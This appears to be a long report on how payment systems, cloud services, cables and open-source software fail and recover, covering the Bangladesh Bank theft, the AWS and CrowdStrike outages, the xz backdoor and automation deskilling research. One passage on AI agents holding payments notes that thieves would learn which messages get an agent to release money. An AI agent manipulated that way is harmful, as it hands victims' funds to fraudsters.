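In February 2016 thieves used the Swift system to steal from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, which kept dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The payment software worked as designed. The thieves' messages appeared to come from Bangladesh Bank and passed the authentication checks. On Thursday 4 February the thieves asked the New York Fed to make 35 payments, worth about $951 million in total. Most of what the public knows about the next few days comes from officials and institutions that were blaming one another.

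The New York Fed initially rejected all 35 of the thieves' payment requests as badly submitted, a source close to Bangladesh Bank told Fortune (2016) that June. When the thieves resent them, it paid five and stopped 30. The 30 were worth $850 million and lacked details about the recipients, according to a Bangladesh Bank document described in American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*. These reports do not establish whether an employee or a software filter stopped them. The New York Fed said its procedures had worked properly.

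Four of the five payments, totalling about $81 million, went to the Philippines. The fifth sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but the thieves had written "fandation" instead of "foundation". In March, officials told Fortune (2016) that Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, noticed the mistake and asked Bangladesh Bank about it. Financial Advisor's *New York Fed Had Major Lapse in Theft, Bangladesh Says* reported that the Bangladesh Bank document credited the Sri Lankan bank that received the money with noticing it. In both versions, a commercial bank questioned a payment that had already passed through the New York Fed, and the $20 million came back.

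The New York Fed also had doubts and sent Bangladesh Bank two queries dated 4 February, but a critic of its handling told The Daily Star that it had already made the payments. Few people were at work because the weekend in Bangladesh is Friday and Saturday, and a printer fault also helped hide the fraud until the Saturday. According to The Daily Star, the thieves did not get the money until 9 February, five days after the first queries. Someone who read those queries promptly could have asked the bank in the Philippines to freeze it. Most of the $81 million disappeared.

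### Ireland without its main banks

Bank staff were at work or on call during each of these failures. In 1970, however, an industrial dispute closed Ireland's main banks from 1 May to 17 November, according to the Sizzltek wiki's *Irish bank strikes (1966–1976)*. Payments between banks stopped. Cash ran short in some places because the banks were not moving it to where people needed it, and the central bank had no practical way to get more notes into circulation. *The Cheque Republic* (2016), an article on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, describes how people kept writing cheques to each other.

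A cheque is normally an instruction to a bank. The recipient deposits it, and her bank collects the money from the payer's bank, which first checks that the payer has enough. While the banks were closed, none of this could happen, so a cheque became a promise that the money would be there when they reopened. A shopkeeper who took a £20 cheque from a farmer could keep it or sign it over to a supplier who trusted either the farmer or him. The cheque could settle several debts this way before it reached a bank.

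Antoin Murphy's *Money in an Economy without Banks*, the best-known study of the closure, attributes the public's success to its "vast pool of information" about who was creditworthy (quoted in *Reason*). Ireland's roughly 11,000 pubs and 12,000 shops stood in for the banks. A publican who had served a customer for years had a good idea of whether the customer's cheque would clear, perhaps better than the bank manager's. In Emerson's terms, the public had found another source for part of what bank staff provided, so the staff gained less leverage by staying away.

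The Irish economy's continued growth in 1970 is weak evidence that it managed perfectly well without banks, although popular accounts often draw that conclusion. The economy had been doing well beforehand and might have grown faster with the banks open. Krüger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, argues that credit from shops and neighbours could replace bank money only up to a point. Nobody had a workable way to clear cheques, so unpaid ones piled up every week, increasing the risk to anyone holding them. Krüger expects that if the closure had lasted much longer, people would have started refusing cheques to protect themselves, and the economy would have suffered.

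Instant electronic payments would be much harder to replace in this way. A cheque can change hands while the bank is shut, but an instant payment does not exist until the banks' computers have approved and settled it, which TIPS almost always does within five seconds. If those computers are down, the payer has nothing to give the shop that it could pass on to its supplier. A supermarket cashier also knows less about her customers than a publican did in 1970, and an online shop may know only a delivery address. Businesses that trade regularly could still deliver goods and wait for payment, and people could write IOUs. But few sellers now have much practice at judging whether a customer will pay, because instant payment saves them from having to.

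A strike by bank staff would also have different effects today. Payment apps might keep working until something needed repair, whereas a computer failure would stop those payments immediately, however many staff were at work.

### AI agents and human intervention

The ECB planned new automation for 2026 that moves money between T2 and TIPS by fixed rules, such as topping up a balance that falls below a set amount. TIPS had six short disruptions to instant payments in 2025, and its self-healing mechanism ended each within three minutes. AI agents could do more of the work that fixed rules leave to people, such as comparing a changed account number with a supplier's past invoices, writing to the customer or tracing a payment that appears in only one bank's records.

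The three failures suggest where agents would help most. Current models could easily have read Knight's 97 emails before the market opened and linked them to that week's software change. An agent on duty in Dhaka on a Friday would have seen the New York Fed's queries. The T2 fault would have been harder to diagnose, because even the vendor had not seen it before, but an agent could have tested the hardware explanation while staff searched the database.

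Human error caused 12% of major technology incidents at EU financial firms in 2025, according to *Pensions sector among least affected by major ICT incidents in 2025*, a European Pensions article on a review by the EU's financial supervisors. Supporters of automation can also cite this figure, but it leaves out the incidents that people prevented or cut short.

Financial regulators sometimes prefer automated controls to human monitoring. The SEC criticised Knight for a system that "relied entirely on human monitoring", because no one could react as fast as the router was trading. SEC rules require brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits, and require the chief executive to certify those controls every year. The SEC also said that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The same requirements apply to a broker whose orders come from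 an AI agent. EU data protection law, by contrast, generally lets people demand human intervention when software alone has made a decision that seriously affects them, such as closing their account. Human intervention can correct a wrongly closed account, but it comes too late to stop a payment that has already settled.

Finality is a reason to give agents more freedom to hold payments than to release them. If an agent releases a payment by mistake, the money may be gone for good, whereas a mistaken hold delays it. Thieves would also soon learn which messages get an agent to release payments. But late payments do harm too, as the Greek pensioners found in 2025. An agent that held one in every thousand payments would stop more than 400 a day in T2 alone, and employees would have to examine each one before the evening deadline.

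## How networks, cloud services and shared software are kept running

A bank or court may own few of the computers it uses. It can rent them from a cloud company, reach them over cables that other firms repair, and run programs built partly from free code that volunteers maintain. A fault in one of these shared systems can stop thousands of institutions at once, and most of them can only wait for outside engineers to fix it.

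### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, services began to fail in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. The region is a group of data centres that many customers use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened and gives all times in US Pacific time.

The trouble started with DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services rely on. A program connecting to DynamoDB first looks up the database's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of the machines to contact. A service of this size has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change whenever AWS adds a machine or one fails, so AWS had automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new list of addresses, called a plan. Three copies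 of a second program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

That night two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays and worked slowly through its list of addresses.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
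3. The second Enactor then started a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the newer plan. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This left DynamoDB's main address record empty.

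From 11:48 p.m., programs that looked up DynamoDB in the region got no address and could not connect. The automation could not repair the record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to correct it by hand. They traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15, their temporary fixes had restored some internal tools they needed to finish the repair. By 2:25 they had restored all the addresses, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes.

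By then a second failure had begun in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. For each physical server, an EC2 management system holds a lease, a temporary record that it manages the server. It has to check in with the server every few minutes to keep the lease. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been running out since 11:48. Virtual computers that were already running carried on normally, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

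When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished. Each failed attempt added another to the queue, and the system made no progress. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, so engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to make things worse. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28.

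The backlog then caused a third problem. New virtual computers started up before their network settings arrived, so an automatic health check marked healthy equipment as faulty and kept taking it out of service and putting it back. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m., and AWS puts the end of the whole event at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began. Operators finished restoring the last affected clusters of Redshift, a data analysis service, at 4:05 the next morning.

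The missing addresses account for less than three of those hours. Engineers spent most of the remaining time on the after-effects. If the outage had been half as long, far fewer leases might have expired. The total time to repair a shared system therefore depends partly on how quickly someone makes the first repair.

AWS engineers made several of the repairs by slowing or stopping automation. After the outage, AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. Its engineers could do this because they had the authority to switch the programs off and knew enough to manage without them. Customers had neither that authority nor that knowledge, and for almost three hours they could not open a support request because a system holding account data returned invalid responses that locked them out. AWS published no staffing figures with its description of the outage,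 so the outage is poor evidence about how many engineers such a repair needs.

### Computers and cables that need hands-on repair

Engineers can repair a DNS record remotely, but some faults require a person to be physically present. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software. The update made the software look for a twenty-first value in a list of twenty. Because the software runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction.

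The usual fix was for a technician to start the computer in a restricted mode, delete one file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too. Restarting a machine many times sometimes worked, and Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick. If each machine had needed 15 minutes of someone's time, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work.

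Many organisations had their own technicians, so the work went on in parallel, and CrowdStrike reported after six days that over 97% of the affected software was running again. Delta Air Lines took longer than its competitors to recover. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand.

The technicians who had to repair the computers had no say over the update. CrowdStrike's customers could postpone new versions of its program, but this kind of update went to all of them at once, so they could not test it on a few machines first. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages and to give customers more control over their timing.

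Undersea cables, which carry nearly all data between continents, depend on far fewer people. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reports 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from fishing gear and ships' anchors. To repair one, engineers on shore send light down the cable and time its reflection to estimate where the break is. A ship loads spare cable and sails to the spot once the countries whose waters it will work in have given permission. The crew drags a hook along the seabed to raise each end of the cable. Technicians then join the glass fibres, each about as thin as a hair, to those in a new length of cable and lower the repaired cable to the seabed.

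The Verge counted 77 cable ships in 2024, but only 22 of them were designated for repairs. With 150 to 200 faults a year, each repair ship would handle an average of seven to nine. People in well-connected countries seldom notice a fault because operators send the traffic through other cables until the repair is finished.

Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it on 15 January 2022. A repair ship had to come from Papua New Guinea, thousands of kilometres away, and the connection returned on 22 February, after 38 days. Satellites restored some service in the meantime but could not carry the usual traffic. That outage alone brought the cable's availability for 2022 below 90%. More network engineers in Tonga would have made little difference, because the repair required a ship.

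### How many developers a project can lose

When the people who understand a piece of software leave, the loss is much harder to notice than a broken cable, because the software keeps running. In 1994 a NIST employee posted a mock announcement of the death of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, after colleagues at a meeting had objected to using Python because it depended on him. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) uses the episode to illustrate the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave most of a software project without anyone who knows it. The name refers to those developers being hit by a truck.

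Their algorithm estimates this number from a project's record of changes. It first scores how well each developer knows each file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

DOA stands for degree of authorship. FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes she has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it 10 times, while Ben has changed it twice. Ana scores 5.68 and Ben scores 2.85. A developer counts as an expert on a file if she scores at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score, so Ana is the only expert.

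The algorithm then removes developers one at a time, starting with whoever is an expert on the most files, until fewer than half of the files have an expert left. For example, in a project with ten files, Ana might be the only expert on five, Ben on three and Chen on two. Removing Ana leaves five files with an expert, which is still half, so the algorithm continues. Removing Ben as well leaves only two, so the truck factor is 2. If Ana had been the only expert on six files, the truck factor would have been 1.

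The researchers also asked developers whether the results were right, and received valid answers for 67 projects. In 84% of those answers, developers agreed at least partly with the list of main authors, but in only 53% did they agree at least partly with the truck factor itself. The algorithm is evidently better at finding who knows the code than at predicting what would happen without them. The result can also change greatly depending on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included thousands of short installation recipes from contributors, and 2 when it left them out.

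Most popular projects have low truck factors. The 2016 study found a truck factor of 1 or 2 in 65% of 133 popular projects on GitHub. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) found that 57% of 1,932 popular projects had a truck factor of 1 and another 25% had a truck factor of 2.

The concentration is even greater across all public code. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and reports that in 96.5% of them a single developer made at least half of the commits, or recorded changes. This measure counts commits instead of files, and 84% of the projects only ever had one developer, so many are probably exercises or experiments that nobody else uses. But even in projects with several developers, one person made at least half the commits in nearly four out of five. Such counts can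 easily mislead when one person uses several names or email addresses. Before the researchers merged these identities, about 12 million projects had wrongly seemed to depend on two or more people.

Long-established software can depend on very few people too. GNU coreutils supplies basic commands, such as those for copying and listing files, on most Linux systems. The project's ten most active contributors made nearly 98% of its commits, according to *Rust Coreutils* (2026). The top ten made less than 65% in a newer project that is rewriting the same commands in Rust, a more modern programming language. New contributors have joined the rewrite every year, so it may provide the replacement contributors that the older project has struggled to attract.

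### How often maintainers leave

Lange and colleagues point out that most open source contributors are volunteers who can leave without notice. An engineer interviewed for *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) had used a tool for labelling AI training data until its developer graduated and nobody took over. Eventually, the only way to install it was with a list of compatible software versions the engineer happened to have saved.

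Estimates of how common this is vary widely. The 2019 study looked for projects that had lost all the developers in their truck factor, and *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) did the same with a much larger sample. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) looked for Java libraries, reusable pieces of code, that had stopped receiving new versions. *MALTA* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) scored the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, mainly on recent changes and how promptly maintainers dealt with proposed ones.

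| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Avelino and colleagues, 2019 | 1,932 popular GitHub projects | 16% lost all their core developers, and 41% of those recovered |
| Nourry and colleagues, 2024 | 36,464 GitHub projects with at least 20 stars and 10 contributors | 90% lost all their core developers at least once, and 27% of those recovered |
| Hasan and colleagues, 2025 | 403,048 Java libraries | 21% to 27% of those created in 2015–2021 stopped releases within a year |
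| Panter and Eisty, 2026 | 9,918 Debian packages that looked up to date | 62% showed signs of abandonment |

The gap between 16% and 90% is partly due to popularity, since the 2019 sample came from the most popular projects in six programming languages. Different definitions probably contribute too. The 2019 study counted a developer as gone only if the project had received a commit at least a year after her last one, so a project where everybody stopped at once did not qualify. It also left out projects that described themselves as unmaintained. Nourry and colleagues counted any developer as gone after a year without commits. Their 90% therefore includes many projects that simply ended, while the 2019 study excluded some projects of that kind.

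A project without recent changes may be finished rather than abandoned. More than a fifth of the abandoned Java libraries had been releasing versions for over two years, and Hasan and colleagues suggest that some of them no longer needed updates. The Debian figure has a similar weakness, because Panter and Eisty found no earlier commit history for 3,056 of their 11,047 packages and treated all of these as untouched for ten years. But their basic point does not depend on the exact percentage. Administrators often check whether they have the latest version of a package, and a package can pass that check years after its maintainer has left.

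In the 2019 study, a single new developer was enough to revive the project in 86% of recoveries. The researchers surveyed 33 people who had taken over such projects. Most had stepped in because they used the software themselves, and their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the project's code. Someone may be able and willing to do the repairs when the only person who can grant that permission has stopped answering email. The licence allows her to copy the code and start a separate project, but then she has to persuade the users to switch.

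A small number of heavily used software projects matter much more to society than the average project. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, modelled how changes in maintenance would spread through 718,750 Python packages and attributed about 80% of the total effect to 0.1% of them, or roughly 700. Although the figure comes from a model, it suggests that governments and companies could protect much of the Python code they use by paying for the upkeep of a few hundred packages.

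### AI-written code and the truck factor

All of these measures assume that developers know the code they submit. If Ana pastes in code from a chatbot without reading it closely, she gets credit in the record of changes for knowledge she may not have. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) simulated how the truck factor changes when developers lose this credit.

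They collected code files in which developers had left links to their ChatGPT conversations. Comparing the conversations with the files, they found that developers had copied an average of 39% of the code exactly (the median was 31%). They then took 24 well-known projects and assumed that each developer had used AI in 10% of her files, then in 20%, and so on up to 50%. They deducted 39% of the lines she had added to those files and recalculated the truck factor, using a different expertise formula that counts lines of code and lowers a developer's score as time passes since her last change.

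Of the 120 truck factors calculated, 87 changed, and 86 of those fell, usually by about two developers. React Native, a tool for building phone apps, fell from 68 to 60 in the most extreme scenario. Linux fell from 604 to 564. These starting values are far above the 2019 study's highest value of 26, probably in large part because of the new formula. The levels are therefore not comparable between the two studies, and the direction of change is more informative than the numbers.

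The simulation shows that the measure is sensitive to AI use, but it provides no evidence of what developers understand. The researchers assumed that people learn less from code they copy, citing research mostly on students. A developer who spends a day testing and correcting a chatbot's code might know it better than code she wrote herself five years ago. The 39% figure comes mainly from very small projects, half of which had a single contributor. It covers only files whose developers chose to link to their chatbot conversations.

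Developers have since moved from copying code from a chatbot to having AI agents write entire changes, so the 39% is probably too low for many projects today. If Ana and Ben approve such changes after a quick look, the record could show a truck factor of 2 even though nobody knows most of the files. AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in unfamiliar code would make losing Ana less serious, but the truck factor doesn't account for that either.

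### How an exhausted maintainer lost control of xz

The truck factor measures the risk to a project from people leaving, but someone who joins can also harm it. The file compression program xz is part of most Linux systems. Lasse Collin, an unpaid developer in Finland, maintained it almost alone for many years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements.

In spring 2022, other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that xz was an "unpaid hobby project". He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish new versions.

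In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. Tatschner, Heinl and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* that the malicious code was disguised as test files. When someone built the program, this code became part of the finished library. From there it could interfere with SSH, the service administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and give the attacker control of the machine.

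Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by chance while running speed tests on a database. He noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and traced the cause. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. The infected versions had reached test editions of Debian, Fedora and some other Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers run. Collin took back the project and removed the malicious code.

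Collin remained the project's senior maintainer throughout and could have rejected any change. But he could no longer check what went into a release, because the person he trusted to share the work was the attacker. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* describes the general pattern, in which a few developers hold most of a project's knowledge and permissions, and their burnout leaves a gap that malicious people can exploit.

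Anyone monitoring the health of xz would have seen it improve. Jia Tan had joined as a second active maintainer, releases were more frequent, and the project's truck factor could have risen once Jia Tan had contributed enough work. Tatschner and colleagues suggest that better funding for Collin might have prevented the attack. It would probably have helped him resist the pressure to hand over work, but he still would not have known who Jia Tan was. A second person reviewing each release might have caught the attack, but xz had nobody to spare for that.

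### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

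The maintainers had known about one of the flaws for two years, since an outside security audit pointed to it in 2024. But nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and every possible fix had drawbacks. Some would have broken existing websites, some might have given attackers new ways to crash a server, and others would have required changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, said its security team decided by consensus and feared making the wrong choice. The few developers who knew the core of PHP well enough were also busy with other duties, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

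In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, working with AI, built attacks that took over servers (Whittaker, *PHP had a rough week for security*, 2026). OpenAI said that advanced AI had found PHP2Shell before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026), but human auditors had come across one of the flaws two years earlier, and AI helped to show how dangerous it was. Defenders also nearly lost their head start, since Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

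Operators still had to install the published fixes. InfoQ reported that they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the corrected version and how to tell whether it was in place. By the end of the month, Whittaker wrote that operators had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. The emergency went better than it might have because the researchers told the maintainers first and many operators acted quickly.

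The foundation had anticipated some of this. In May it had announced a security team with one paid position, for a lead who would pass urgent findings between researchers and maintainers, with volunteers helping on other tasks. It named Volker Dusch, one of the managers of a recent PHP release, to the post (The PHP Foundation, 2026). The job was full-time but lasted only six months, and it was created partly because of a growing number of AI-generated vulnerability reports, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*. Many of the maintainers who have to read those reports are volunteers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the whole project had one full-time employee, and understaffing was a likely cause of the emergency.

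More staff would have shortened the queue, but the 2024 flaw also went unfixed for so long because no one chose among the proposed fixes. AI could have drafted all of them in an afternoon, but someone would still have had to decide which websites and add-ons to break, and to answer to their owners. Finding flaws now takes much less work, while PHP still has only a small group of people who can make such decisions.

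On 19 November, PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). One of the fixes was for PHP2Shell, because the October repair had been incomplete. Operators who had rushed to install that repair had to update their servers again.

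## Which human tasks automation removes and which it leaves

AI tools now find flaws in PHP faster than its maintainers can decide how to fix them. Automation often divides work this way, taking over the routine tasks in a job and leaving people those nobody has worked out how to automate. The remaining tasks, called residual tasks, tend to be harder than the automated ones, and people get less practice at them.

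### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a highly automated plant may depend more on its operators' skill than a simple one does. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to do without them. But designers can automate only what they understand, so operators are left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Most of these tasks involve watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

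Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. After years of watching a machine, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own last correction. Because she takes over only when something has gone wrong, she needs to be more skilled than an ordinary operator.

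Operators' knowledge of a process also fades once it is automated. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what is going on. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act on an alarm at once has very little information to go on.

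Operators also struggle to monitor the automation. Experiments on attention have shown that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A company that installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator still expects the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

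Bainbridge's remedies depended on the process. If a process is cheap and simple to stop, it should stop automatically. If a failure can do serious damage within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable, they should not build the plant. Otherwise operators need practice, either running the process by hand for part of each shift or using a simulator. A simulator cannot include faults that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

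Automation can leave people unprepared for hard cases, but some of the experiments Bainbridge cited suggest it can also help with them. In one cockpit simulator, pilots with a lot to do controlled the aircraft better with an autopilot. In another study, pilots planned more thoroughly during an aircraft emergency if the autopilot was flying, perhaps because they had more time to think. Bainbridge did not estimate which effect is larger.

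### Why rare faults cause most of the downtime

Suppose automatic repair fixes 99% of a system's faults in six minutes (0.1 hours) each, and people need 100 hours for each of the rest. Out of 1,000 faults, the automatic repairs account for 990 × 0.1 = 99 hours of downtime and the human repairs for 10 × 100 = 1,000 hours. The 1% of faults that need people cause about 91% of the downtime. Making the automatic repairs instantaneous would cut total downtime by 9%, while halving the time people take would cut it by 45%.

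If the system fails once every 1,000 hours, as in the earlier availability example, a technician handles almost nine faults a year without automatic repair. With automatic repair, she handles one about every 11 years, or three or four in a career. A technician responsible for 50 systems with automatic repair would still handle about four faults a year. Large cloud companies can therefore keep their engineers in practice more easily than a single court or bank can, though AWS engineers still met a failure in 2025 for which they had no procedure.

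Automatic repair can still be worthwhile. Suppose that before automation people fixed an easy fault in one hour and, because they were well practised, a hard one in 60. The same 1,000 faults would have caused 990 + 600 = 1,590 hours of downtime. Automation lowers that to 1,099 hours, even though hard repairs now take 100. The institution would be worse off on average only if lack of practice lengthened a hard repair to more than about 149 hours. But the outages people experience would change from many short ones to a few that last for days.

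### The O-ring and weak-link models

The economics paper *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the same problem by assuming that the quality of the output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although most of the shuttle's other parts worked.

Consider a process with nine automated tasks, each of quality 0.999, and one human task of quality 0.95:

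0.999⁹ × 0.95 = 0.94

If lack of practice lowers the human task to 0.70, the result is 0.69. Making the nine machines perfect would add less than 0.01 in either case. Suppose the employer could also buy a machine that does the last task at 0.90. While the human works at 0.95, the machine would lower the total to 0.89, so the employer has no reason to buy it. Once the human has slipped to 0.70, the same machine would raise the total from 0.69 to 0.89. Automating nine tasks can therefore lead the employer to automate the tenth, even if the machine for it never improves.

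The loss of skill in this example is Bainbridge's idea. Gans and Goldfarb emphasise an opposite effect. Their worker has a fixed amount of time, so when machines take over some tasks, she can spend more time on the others and do them better. Her income can rise, because doing the final task well is worth more when the earlier tasks have also gone well. They conclude that measures that only count how many of a job's tasks AI could do will overstate job losses. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the work. A bank employee who no longer types in court orders has more time for the difficult ones and sees many of them, while an operator who takes over once in 11 years gains time but has nothing to practise on.

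The multiplication assumes that every task is essential and that no later step can catch an earlier mistake, as a commercial bank did when it questioned the misspelled "fandation" payment. In the example, the human task is also part of every case. That is true for a judge who must sign every judgment, but not for an operator who takes over in 1% of cases. For the operator, the same fall from 0.95 to 0.70 lowers the average result only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Customers with difficult cases would notice the decline, but it would be hard for a manager to see in the average.

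Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a related model of the whole economy, in which the quantities of different tasks combine instead of their qualities:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the amount of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Ten tasks at 10 units each then give an output of 1. Doubling nine of them raises output to 1.8, and making those nine infinite raises it only to 10. The tenth task is a weak link because it limits total output however much machines produce of the other nine. In the full model, workers can also move to the remaining tasks, which raises the limit.

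Jones and Tonetti applied a version of this model to American data and estimated that 87% of productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

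These dates depend on uncertain inputs. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic". In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario he attributes to Jones. His figure is higher mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

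A more important assumption for institutions is that there is no "de-automation", meaning that people never take back a task once machines have taken it over. That is reasonable for a study of whole decades, but it leaves out the hours or weeks when a system is down and staff have to do its work by hand. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring harm sooner, because an attacker needs to damage only one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

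People can keep doing a task long after a machine could do it, because automating the task would mean changing other parts of the business too. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T replaced the telephone operators who connected calls by hand. Automatic switching was invented in the late nineteenth century, but AT&T took decades to adopt it because so many other parts of the business were organized around the operators.

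### Evidence that people lose skills

The best-known recent study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced the system, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI.

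The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Unless the AI reduced detection even when it was in use, the patients or working conditions had probably changed. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced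 doctors to lose a skill they still used without AI in almost half of their examinations. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to highlight something, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Pilots are a closer test of Bainbridge's argument because they do take over from automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still mostly scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample is small, and there were no earlier measurements to show how much skill each pilot had lost. Still,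 the results suggest that Bainbridge worried too much about physical skill but was right about diagnosis, which is most of what operators do in banks and data centres.

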